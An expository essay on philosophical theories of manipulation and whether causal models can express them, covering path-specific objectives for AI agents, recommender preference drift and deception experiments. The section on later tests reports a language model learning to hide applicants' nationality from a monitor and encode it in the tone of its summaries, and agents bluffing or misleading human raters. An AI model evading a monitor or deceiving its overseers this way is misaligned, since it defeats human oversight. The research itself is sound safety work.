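# Philosophical theories of manipulation and whether causal graphs can express them

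## What is manipulation, and what would it take for a causal graph to express it?

Manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or do something they otherwise would not. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving people good reasons, and with coercion, which works by making the consequences of refusal too bad to accept. They agree much less about what manipulation itself is. For a long time, few of them studied it for its own sake. It came up mostly in fields such as medical ethics, where a patient's consent is commonly thought to be invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation.

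A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. Manipulation is a kind of causal influence, since the manipulator does something and the target changes as a result. A detailed enough graph of that influence might therefore show what makes it manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle last revised in March 2026, opens with a man called Irving who wants a woman called Tonya to change her plan. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. The entry lists ten things he might do instead, among them these:

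- exaggerate the advantages of the course he prefers and the drawbacks of hers;
- make her feel guilty about what she plans to do;
- nag her until she gives in;
- make her doubt her own judgment, so that she relies on his (often called gaslighting);
- let her know that he will sulk or end the friendship if she goes ahead (emotional blackmail).

Any of these could reasonably be called manipulation, though the details can change the verdict. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, she may deserve to be made to feel guilty about it. The tactics have little in common, which makes it hard for one theory to cover them all. Exaggeration misleads her, but a threat to sulk may be sincere, and nagging is hard to miss. Most theorists start with some of these tactics and try to extend their account to the rest. Some hold that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is a form of trickery, and others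 that it is a form of pressure.

### Which influences are in question

In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle treats manipulation as one of several forms of power. He borrows a definition from the political scientist Robert Dahl, on which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all fit this definition. The hard part is distinguishing manipulation from coercion and from persuasion.

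Not all influence that falls between rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. A candidate who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put people off smoking without telling them anything new. Neither is coercion, or rational persuasion in any strict sense, yet it would be odd to call the candidate a manipulator. A theory has to identify a feature that guilt trips and nagging share but dressing well for an interview lacks.

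The word "manipulation" also covers influence that works on a person's circumstances more than on their mind. Noggle takes an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith then climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down, bring him back and ask the clinic to keep him overnight. He has fooled the police but not the admitting officer, who now has no workable alternative to letting him in. Noggle calls influence on the mind psychological manipulation and influence on circumstances situational manipulation, and compares them to a trick and a trap. He concedes in his encyclopedia entry that the distinction is hard to maintain. Irving's threat to end his friendship with Tonya changes her real options, so it should count as situational, but it seems to tamper with her mind at least as directly as Iago tampers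 with Othello's by leaving a handkerchief where it will mislead him.

In philosophers' thought experiments about free will, "manipulation" means that a neuroscientist, a supernatural being or a programme of indoctrination rewrites all or most of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this global manipulation, and calls tactics like Irving's ordinary manipulation. Most people feel that someone reprogrammed in this way does not act freely, and incompatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism cannot both be real, argue that a deterministic universe would put everyone in much the same position. Few philosophers have asked whether a guilt trip is a smaller version of this reprogramming. Ordinary manipulation is harder to define, because Tonya keeps her own mind and makes her own choice.

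### What it is, and when it is wrong

A theory of manipulation has to explain which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. The encyclopedia entry calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Cohen (2025) sets the same two tasks for a theory in *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of his book on manipulation.

Calling an act manipulation does not settle whether it was wrong overall. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. He has clearly manipulated her, and most people would say he was right to. One can hold that the manipulation counted against what he did (philosophers call this a pro tanto wrong) but that the lives saved outweighed it. One can also hold that manipulation in such a case is not wrong at all.

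A definition of manipulation and a view of when it is wrong also constrain each other. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then people may influence each other only by rational persuasion or perhaps coercion, which hardly anyone would accept.

Philosophers disagree about how much the negative connotation of "manipulation" should guide its definition. Noggle cites Marcia Baron for the view that any adequate account must explain why people ordinarily disapprove of manipulation, and Allen Wood for the view that the word should be defined in non-moral terms, leaving the morality of manipulation to be argued separately. Wood's approach seems easier to express in a causal graph, since a graph of causes contains no moral judgments. On Baron's approach, a graph that classified every case correctly might still fail to explain why people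 disapprove of manipulation.

Noggle and Cohen published book-length theories of manipulation within months of each other in 2025, as De Marco and Davies note in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. Noggle thinks manipulation has a single nature, which is to induce mistakes. Cohen (2025) denies that it is inherently bad and doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define it. De Marco and Davies also announce an exchange between the two men for September 2026, with commentaries to follow in March 2027.

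### How a causal graph works

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a light is on or how much someone earns. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. The graph contains no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It can still represent people responding to each other repeatedly. If Irving nags, Tonya resists, and he nags harder, each round gets its own variables and the arrows run forward in time.

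The same graph can have different meanings, several of which Dawid (2024) surveys in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, so users have to say which one they intend. Here, arrows always stand for causes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The height of the flame depends on the gas level and on whether someone presses the igniter, so the graph has an arrow into "flame" from each. The arrows do not show how the two combine. That takes a function, here flame = gas level × igniter, so there is no flame without a spark, however high the gas. A structural causal model is a graph plus one such function for each variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formal version, which has four parts: variables inside the model, outside factors that the model does not explain, a function for each inside variable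 that sets its value from its direct causes and its own outside factor, and a probability distribution over the outside factors.

The functions make it possible to compute the result of an intervention. Intervening on a variable means setting its value in a way that overrides its usual causes. For example, if someone poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match, the flame would no longer depend on the gas knob. In the model, one replaces the equation for the flame with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The change then affects the meat but not the knob.

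Some philosophers explain causation itself in terms of what one could "manipulate", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* covers their theories. They use the word to mean setting a variable, as a scientist does in an experiment. This sense doesn't imply anything underhand, so you can manipulate a person in this sense by telling them a plain truth.

### The ferry

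A small model is enough to represent Irving and Tonya in this framework. Tonya plans to take tonight's ferry. Irving wants her to stay at home, and he knows whether the crossing is dangerous. Tonya does not know, and she trusts him.

| Variable | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| X | the ferry is dangerous (1) or safe (0) | 1 with probability 0.2 |
| M | Irving warns her (1) or does not (0) | Irving chooses, knowing X |
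| B | Tonya believes the ferry is dangerous (1) or safe (0) | B = M |
| Y | she stays at home (1) or sails (0) | Y = B |
| U | Irving's payoff | U = Y |

The graph is a single chain, X → M → B → Y → U. No arrow runs directly from X to B, because Tonya cannot see the state of the sea for herself, and none runs directly from X to U, because Irving gains from her staying whether or not the crossing is dangerous. The danger affects Irving's payoff only through M, B and Y, which are called mediators.

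M is a decision. Everitt and colleagues leave a decision without a function until the agent adopts a policy, and they read an arrow into it as information the agent has when deciding. The arrow from X to M therefore means that Irving can see X, whether or not he acts on it. If he warns Tonya exactly when the ferry is dangerous, so that M = X, she stays at home with probability 0.2, his expected payoff is 0.2, and her belief is always true. If he warns her whatever the sea is like, she always stays at home, his payoff is 1, and her belief is false with probability 0.8.

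Interventions show why the direction of the arrows matters. Suppose Irving follows the first policy. An onlooker who hears the warning can infer that the ferry is dangerous. But if someone forces the warning by sending Tonya a message in Irving's name, the probability of danger stays at 0.2, because the warning does not affect the danger. Tonya still believes the message and stays at home.

We can also use the model to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened on a particular night if one thing had been different. Suppose the ferry was safe, but Irving warned Tonya anyway and she stayed. To find out what would have happened if he had said nothing, we keep X at 0, replace the rule for M with M = 0 and work forward. B and Y both become 0, so Tonya sails. The warning therefore made the difference, and the model exactly captures Dahl's idea of power, since Irving got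 Tonya to do what she would not otherwise have done. But a true warning on a dangerous night would give the same result. A structural causal model can easily represent influence, but it is harder to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

The choice of variables partly determines which tactics a model can represent. The ferry model has a variable for what Tonya believes but none for guilt, fear or friendship, so it can represent Irving's exaggerations but not his sulking, unless someone adds a variable for how bad refusing would be for her. Whether an arrow counts as direct also depends on what else is in the model. If Tonya's trust or attention is added between M and B, the direct link becomes an indirect one. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, asks what makes a model apt for the situation it represents. That question matters here because a theorist who picks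 the variables after deciding which tactics are manipulative can make almost any theory look good.

### Three ways to express a theory

"Can a causal graph express it?" has three readings, and a theory may fail on one and succeed on another.

The first level has only a graph, with some paths labelled legitimate and others manipulative. AI designers have reason to want such labels. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender whose posts affect a user's clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, where the designers object only to the second route. The labels can show which variables an influence passes through, but not how each variable affects the next. If Tonya believed the opposite of everything Irving told her, so that B = 1 − M, the graph would be exactly the same as if she trusted him.

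The second level is a structural causal model. It distinguishes the two Tonyas, and it can represent how likely an outcome is, how strongly one variable depends on another, and what would have happened if Irving had acted differently. A model at this level can express a theory's account of manipulation if that account reduces to such facts.

Some theories seem to need more than a structural causal model. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, such a model can include how guilty she feels and how far the guilt sways her, but equations describing her psychology don't determine how guilty she ought to feel. A supplemented model, the third level, adds a norm, an ideal or a baseline that the causal facts leave open. Some work on what actually caused a given event makes a similar addition. If a plant dies because neither the gardener nor a passing stranger watered it, the equations alone treat the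 two omissions alike, though it is natural to blame only the gardener. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, several theorists have responded to this general kind of problem by distinguishing normal from abnormal conditions, and others have argued against the practice.

The test applies to each theory of manipulation at all three levels, and a theory must meet two requirements to pass at a given level. First, it must give the right verdict on cases where people largely agree, such as gaslighting, which is manipulative, and a plain, true, helpful warning, which is not. Disputed cases cannot decide much, and even the agreed ones are provisional, since a good enough theory might lead people to change their minds about a few of them. Second, the verdict must be right for the reason the theory gives. Suppose a theory holds that Irving's lie is manipulative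 because he hides what he is doing. A graph that marks the arrow from M to B as manipulative gives the right verdict, but nothing in it represents hiding, so it does not express the theory.

The second requirement matters most for supplemented models, because they can pass too easily. A model with a variable called "manipulative", set by hand for each case, will never make an error, but it will also explain nothing. So when a theory succeeds only at the third level, one has to check what was added and whether the causal part of the model still contributes anything.

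## How do path labels try to separate legitimate influence from manipulation?

A path criterion is any rule that classifies influence as legitimate or manipulative by the causal path it takes. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender whose designers need such a rule because they object to clicks won by changing users' opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this kind of objection into a general method for training AI agents.

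Path labels start from the idea of a delicate state, a part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to its goal. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few designers could write down which beliefs a recommender ought to encourage, and it may be unethical to try. The market price of an asset can also be delicate, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

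Designers usually stop an agent from doing something by penalising that behaviour. But to penalise bad changes to people's beliefs, they would have to specify which changes are bad. Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid this problem by removing the agent's incentive to change people's beliefs at all.

### Incentives to control a variable

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can affect that variable and doing so is a way to achieve its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept to improve on an older definition that ignored what the agent could do. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

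A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives a numerical example. A recommender lines up five posts, each linking to the next, to get as many clicks as possible. If the next post is about cats, the user clicks with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the site. If it is about pandas, the user clicks with probability 0.4, but a user who clicks becomes so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the recommender shows pandas.

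To test whether the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions, we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing cat posts. If cat posts don't change opinions, every panda link has a 0.4 chance of a click, and the expected total falls to about 0.66. The change in opinions was therefore contributing to the payoff, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

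In general, let A be the agent's action, Z the variable in question and U the agent's utility. Write Z(a′) for the value that Z would take if the agent chose some other action a′. There is an instrumental control incentive on Z if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation the agent might observe and an action a′ such that

E[U, with Z set to Z(a′)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes, and everything except Z still responds to the action it really took.

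Under this definition, a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on Z if and only if it contains a directed path from A through Z to U. The path is necessary because if no path runs from A to Z, then Z(a′) is the same as Z, and setting Z to Z(a′) changes nothing. If no path runs from Z to U, changing Z doesn't affect U. Everitt and colleagues show that the path is also sufficient: for any graph that contains one, we can choose functions for its variables that produce the incentive.

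A path in the graph shows that an incentive is possible, and the functions determine whether it exists. In the ferry model, M → B → Y → U, Irving has an instrumental control incentive on Tonya's belief because she trusts him. If she ignored him and always believed the ferry was safe, the graph could stay the same, but he would have no such incentive. When she does trust him, he has the incentive on dangerous nights as well as safe ones, since true warnings and lies both work through her belief.

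### From a path-specific effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by using the path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. It compares an action a with a default action ā, but the difference between them affects other variables only along chosen arrows. Each variable responds to the values its causes take under a along those arrows, and to the values they would have had under ā along all the others.

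Suppose an agent's utility depends on its action, on a delicate state Z and on the rest of the world, which Farquhar and colleagues call the robust state. They cut every arrow by which the action could reach Z, including the indirect route through the robust state. Z then stays at Z(ā) whatever the agent does, and the path-specific effect of a is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The second term is simply the utility of the default action, because Z(ā) is the value that Z would really have under ā. It is the same for every a, so subtracting it does not change which action comes out best. The agent can therefore ignore it and maximise

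U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the utility of the action with the delicate state set to the value it would have had under the default action. The robust state still responds to a. If the agent acts repeatedly, one also has to assume a policy for its later actions and hold the whole future course of Z at its default.

With cat posts as the default, the panda recommender now scores pandas at 0.66 and cats at 0.97, so it shows cats. Switching from cats to pandas would actually gain 1.03 clicks, but it loses 0.31 when the path through the user's opinions is cut.

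Everitt and colleagues had earlier suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original preferences would predict. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their objective, with the delicate state held at its starting value. The recommender still has an incentive to offer posts that the user would like, because they raise the predicted clicks.

### The ice cream and the river

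Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, and the reward is only 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying to take it achieves nothing while they are there. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

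A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, earning 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state, and the training objective fixes it at "on the path". The short path is therefore worth nothing under that objective, even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues also calculated each agent's score with a penalty of 11 for barging, and the effect of the path-specific agent acting randomly 10% of the time.

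| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random | adapts if it barges by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agents never received the penalty in training, but they still avoid deliberate barging because it gains them nothing.

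The agent with random actions sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. The objective then holds the person's position at its new value, "in the river", and the agent takes the short path for a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what designers want, since the agent adapts to changes that it did not set out to cause. The agent also has no reason to help the person out of the water.

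The path-specific method removes the agent's incentive to use a state, but leaves it free to affect that state as a side effect. Suppose we change the example so that the agent is heavy enough to run straight down the short path, knocking the person into the river as it passes, and gets its 10 wherever the person ends up. The person's position is then no longer on any causal path from the action to the reward. With that position held at "on the path", running through still scores 10 and the long path still scores 1, so the path-specific agent runs through. It knocks the person into the river without using their position as a means to its goal.

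### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender shows each user an article and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become more interested in the types of article they see. Several recommenders learn side by side, and every ten steps the training procedure replaces the worst of them with copies of the best. Without the method, this process encourages predictable users to keep coming back and to develop even more predictable tastes.

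The researchers labelled preferences delicate and loyalty robust because, in their view, a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service but should not try to change what people like. They then changed the score that decides which recommenders get copied, so that it no longer gave credit for changes in preferences. One version of the score kept preferences at their starting values. Another used the preferences that users would have developed if they had seen random articles, and a third was calculated as if each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

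Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the one based on random articles did slightly better. The recommenders predicted clicks about as accurately as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate, as the researchers intended.

Preferences still drifted, even under a policy that chose articles at random, because users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. They drift faster when the same topic keeps coming up, so a recommender that is good at predicting clicks can narrow its users' tastes even if it has no incentive to.

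The programmers built that tendency into the users, so the experiment cannot show how quickly real people's tastes would change. It also measures how much preferences changed, and such a change need not be manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues had scored the ice cream example against an ideal, but they could not do this for the recommenders because they did not know what a good outcome for users' preferences would be.

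### Choosing a default

The objective is undefined until someone chooses a default action, and that choice can reverse the result. If the panda recommender's default were panda posts, the objective would hold the user's opinions fixed at what they would be after seeing panda posts, so pandas would again score 2 and beat cats.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. The most principled is for designers to pick a policy they trust and simulate how the delicate state would develop under it. If they cannot simulate the whole system well enough, they can use a rule for how the state tends to change by itself. The crudest option is to freeze the state at its current value, which works best when they expect it to change little anyway.

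Whichever default value the designers choose, it must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive to influence the delicate state will return. If they use the value that state would actually take under the agent's own policy, they are back to ordinary training. These technical requirements don't settle which baseline would be morally appropriate.

The designers must also decide in advance which states are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this "a complicated ethical decision" and offer no method for making it. Neither the label nor the default comes from the causal facts, so a path-specific objective is a causal model supplemented by two of the designers' choices. Once they have made those choices, the causal model determines the value of each action.

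### Stability

Removing an incentive makes people safer only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. If a program makes users type a phrase before it deletes their files, they are unlikely to delete anything by accident, but someone who wants to delete the files still can. The method suits states that can withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks.

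Political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. But if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender designed only to interest them would radicalise them anyway. One such example shows that a state is unstable, whereas stability is hard to prove and is usually a matter of degree. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals for safe agents depended on an unstated assumption of stability.

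### Estimating what would have happened

Even with a default in place, experiments usually cannot reveal the path-specific effect of an action over more than one step. In the recommender graph, for example, how active users are next week affects their later clicks directly, along a path that the objective keeps. It also affects which articles they see, and so their later preferences, along a path that the objective cuts. Calculating the effect requires next week's activity under the agent's action for the first path and under the default for the second, but no experiment can put the same users through both versions of the week.

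Programmers can calculate a path-specific effect in a simulation by running it twice with the same random factors. Outside a simulation, designers need further assumptions that experiments cannot confirm. They also need to know the causal graph and observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when that state is a person's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate estimate of the delicate state removes the agent's incentive to influence it, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action.

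Armstrong and Gorman had already raised a difficulty for that argument. They imagine a mobile game that chooses new players' opponents to sell them weapons. If it matches a newcomer with a skilled opponent who carries an expensive mace, the newcomer loses, concludes that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buys a mace, although the two weapons are equally good. The designers therefore tell the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

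But the match also teaches the newcomer how to fight with a mace. In all the system's data, players who have learned about maces have also come to overrate them. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well: players buy maces because they rank them highly, or because they know how to use them. If the system learns the second explanation, it uses knowledge as a proxy for the ranking, so holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it will keep matching newcomers with mace-wielding opponents.

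The team that introduced the incentive concept agreed that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than side effects, since the agent could learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable. The person who proposed the panda example suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed as well, but noted that each variable held fixed leaves the agent less able to maximise purchases.

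The mathematics of path-specific effects still holds in this game. If the designers knew the true function that determines purchases, they could calculate what a player with the new knowledge and the old ranking would buy. But an agent that has to learn this function from experience may never encounter such a player.

### Later tests

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak army, so it attacks whenever it sees a retreat. The army gains 2 if it isn't attacked, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If it always defends, bluffing when it is weak, it averages 2.9. If it retreats when weak, it averages 2.8. The researchers cut the arrow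 from the army's choice to the opponent's choice during training, and the army learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

In the second game, one player knows a number and sends a signal to another, who has to guess it. The sender usually gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. The sender can gain only by influencing the guess, so when the researchers cut that path, no signal was better than any other and the sender learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly. A "shield", a program that rejects any new policy it finds deceptive, worked better, and the shielded sender learned to tell the truth. Shielding requires a definition of deception and a safe policy to start from, and the program checked every possible situation, which would be difficult in a larger game.

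*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cuts paths according to time, without labelling any state delicate. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow from it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that increases its reward several steps later. MONA bases the reward for each action only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. No path then runs from the action through later states to the objective, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those states.

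In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to approve them. Nationality affected how the loans turned out, but a monitor checked the summaries for mentions of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries and use it when deciding, but with MONA it did not.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The model began to convey nationality through the positive or negative tone of its summaries, because its reward again depended on what happened later.

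MONA leaves open the path through the overseer's approval. Because that approval is part of the reward, the agent still has an instrumental control incentive on it. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the agent can gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. Cutting that path too would remove the incentive, but the agent would learn nothing from the overseer about which actions are useful in the long run.

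## Does manipulation bypass the target's reason, and can a graph show it?

Farquhar and colleagues leave designers to decide, one state at a time, which paths an agent should not use. A familiar idea in philosophy offers a general rule, that influence is legitimate if it works through the target's reasoning and manipulative if it bypasses it. This would explain why manipulation seems opposed to rational persuasion, and it fits extreme examples such as hypnosis. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a slightly broader view as the dominant one, that manipulators either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. He means the capacities to reason logically, weigh options against one's values, revise one's views in light of new information, and act on one's judgments.

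Philosophers have meant quite different things by "bypassing reason", and some of them are much easier to draw than others.

### Influence that skips deliberation

If subliminal advertising worked as well as people often suppose, a cinema could flash "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and some of the audience would buy a Coke without having thought about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation treats this as a clear case of bypassing reason, although real subliminal messages are almost certainly much less effective.

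Let M be the message, D the conclusion a viewer reaches by deliberating about whether to have a Coke, and Y whether she buys one. The subliminal message acts through an arrow M → Y that avoids D. To measure its effect along that arrow, we hold deliberation at D(0), the value it would have had without the message:

direct effect = E[Y(1, D(0))] − E[Y(0, D(0))].

Y(m, d) is what the viewer would do if the message were m and her deliberation ended in d. This is a path-specific effect whose only chosen path is M → Y.

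Suppose 20% of the audience would have decided to buy a Coke anyway, and the message makes another 10% buy one without changing what they think. The total and direct effects are both 0.1. A notice saying that Coke is half price might also raise sales from 20% to 30%, but only by changing people's minds. With deliberation held at D(0), sales would stay at 20%, so the direct effect of the notice is 0.

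A path criterion can express this version of the theory. If we label M → Y manipulative, the subliminal message counts as manipulative under both the criterion and the theory because it bypasses deliberation.

The philosopher Eric Cave describes a less exotic way to bypass the target's reason. He distinguishes people's conscious concerns from their unconscious motives, and calls influencing someone through those motives "motive manipulation". Gorin borrows Cave's example of a man who has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. Halfway there, the man stirs up the friend's buried compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. The causal path runs from his words through the compulsion to the friend's choice, without passing through the friend's conscious concerns.

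Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this, and most everyday tactics don't. When Irving nags Tonya or threatens to end their friendship, she thinks about it and gives in. The encyclopedia entry points out that none of his tactics completely bypasses her deliberation, so none would be manipulation if manipulation required literal bypassing. The criterion would also classify some harmless influence as manipulation. If someone shouts "Duck!", people duck before they think, but nobody would call the shout manipulative.

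The verdict can also depend on how the modeller defines D. The friend in Cave's example might well conclude that they had better go back. The influence passes through D if D stands for that conclusion, but bypasses D if it stands for the concerns the friend weighs.

### The candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin's election case is a harder problem for the view that manipulation literally bypasses reason. Jones is running for U.S. president and needs the support of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when he defends his policies. He privately doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some voters infer that he is like them and vote for him for that reason.

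Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters. Yet Jones depends on their rational capacities, because his quotations would achieve nothing if the voters could not infer from them that he shares their faith. The causal path runs from his speeches to that belief, then through deliberation to their votes. If we hold their deliberation at what it would have been without the quotations, adding the quotations does not change their votes, so the direct effect is zero. A devout candidate who gave the same speeches would affect them equally through the same path.

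The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 2012 essay that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative if it involves their rationality. By that test, Jones's influence would not be manipulative. *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014) replies that Dennett's test is incomplete at best, because many factors implicitly affect how people reason.

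### Influence that works because it is hidden

Jones's voters think about their choice, but they don't know what he is doing. Several theorists treat this kind of ignorance as the distinguishing feature of manipulation. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as covert influence, which the target does not know about or does not understand. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, call it "hidden influence". They later specified that targets are not conscious of such influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

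Alan Strudler thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone sets off a series of events that changes what a person does, and that the series works "only because the person is unaware of" it.

Another of Gorin's examples shows what difference this makes to a causal model. Ms. Jackson is ninety, probably has less than six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for one of her lesser ailments. Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by telling her why. He knows that a treatment sounds riskier when patients hear the death rate than when they hear the survival rate, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive, and she decides against it. If he had said that 90% survive, she would have kept demanding it. Suppose she would also have kept demanding it if she had realised his wording was swaying her.

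| | She does not realise that the wording sways her (A = 0) | She realises it (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| He says that 90% survive (F = 0) | demands the treatment (Y = 0) | demands the treatment (Y = 0) |
| He says that 10% do not survive (F = 1) | refuses it (Y = 1) | demands the treatment (Y = 0) |

The rule Y = F × (1 − A) produces this table, and its graph is F → Y ← A. Awareness changes the effect of the doctor's wording on her refusal, which is 1 in the left column and 0 in the right, but it does not lie on the path from the wording to the refusal.

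Emotional blackmail, by contrast, works only if the target knows about it. Tonya must know about Irving's threat to sulk, so the rule is Y = F × A, where F is now the threat and A is her awareness of it. The graph has the same two arrows, but the choices in the bottom row are swapped. Path labels therefore cannot express Strudler's condition, but a structural causal model can. The influence must make a difference when A = 0 and stop making a difference if we set A to 1.

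Susser and colleagues' definition instead requires that the target be unaware of the influence, whether or not awareness would have weakened it. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a customer picks a salad without realising that its position affected him. He might keep the salad even if someone told him, in which case the influence was hidden but did not depend on being hidden. Their definition also needs a standard for what counts as "easily" discovering the influence. A model can include how much effort discovery would take, but not how much effort is too much to expect of someone.

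Under either definition, the modeller has to decide what the target must be unaware of. Jones's voters know that he is quoting Scripture and that he wants their votes, but they do not know that he doubts what he quotes. He meets Strudler's condition if A includes knowledge of his doubts and voters who knew of them would desert him, but not if A covers only knowledge that he is quoting Scripture to win votes.

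Open tactics are the main difficulty for definitions based on hiddenness. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, but they can still succeed. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, therefore holds that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and looks for its defining feature in the influencer's carelessness. Strudler can accept that some manipulation is open, since he offers only a sufficient condition. His problem is that harmless influence can meet that condition. An interviewer might favour a well-dressed candidate without noticing the suit's effect, and might correct for it if he noticed. In that case the suit works only because he is unaware of its effect, so the candidate would be a manipulator under Strudler's condition.

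Defenders of hidden-influence accounts can say that these accounts explain why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot critically examine an influence they have not noticed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. If that is right, a model needs separate variables for awareness and autonomy.

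The doctor's case also bears on nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices. A doctor who reports the odds has to give either the survival rate or the death rate first, so some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the order deliberately is not manipulative. The encyclopedia entry replies that unavoidable jostling on a crowded train does not excuse a passenger who uses it to push a rival for a job out of the door.

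### Influence with a hidden aim

Perhaps the influence can be open, as long as its aim is hidden. Targets who misunderstand the aim may be less likely to consider resisting. Radim Belohrad writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Gregory Whitfield holds that manipulation must use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what the influencer intends.

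To represent Belohrad's condition, a model needs one variable for the influencer's aim and another for the aim the target attributes to the influencer. The condition holds when the values of these two variables differ, so no path label can express it. To test whether the misunderstanding affects the target's choice, we can set the attributed aim to the real one and check whether the choice changes.

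Deniability depends on who else might have acted the same way. Jones can deny being cynical because a sincere believer might give the same speeches. A model could represent this by including candidates with different aims and the probability that each would quote Scripture. It would still need a threshold for how plausible the denial has to be.

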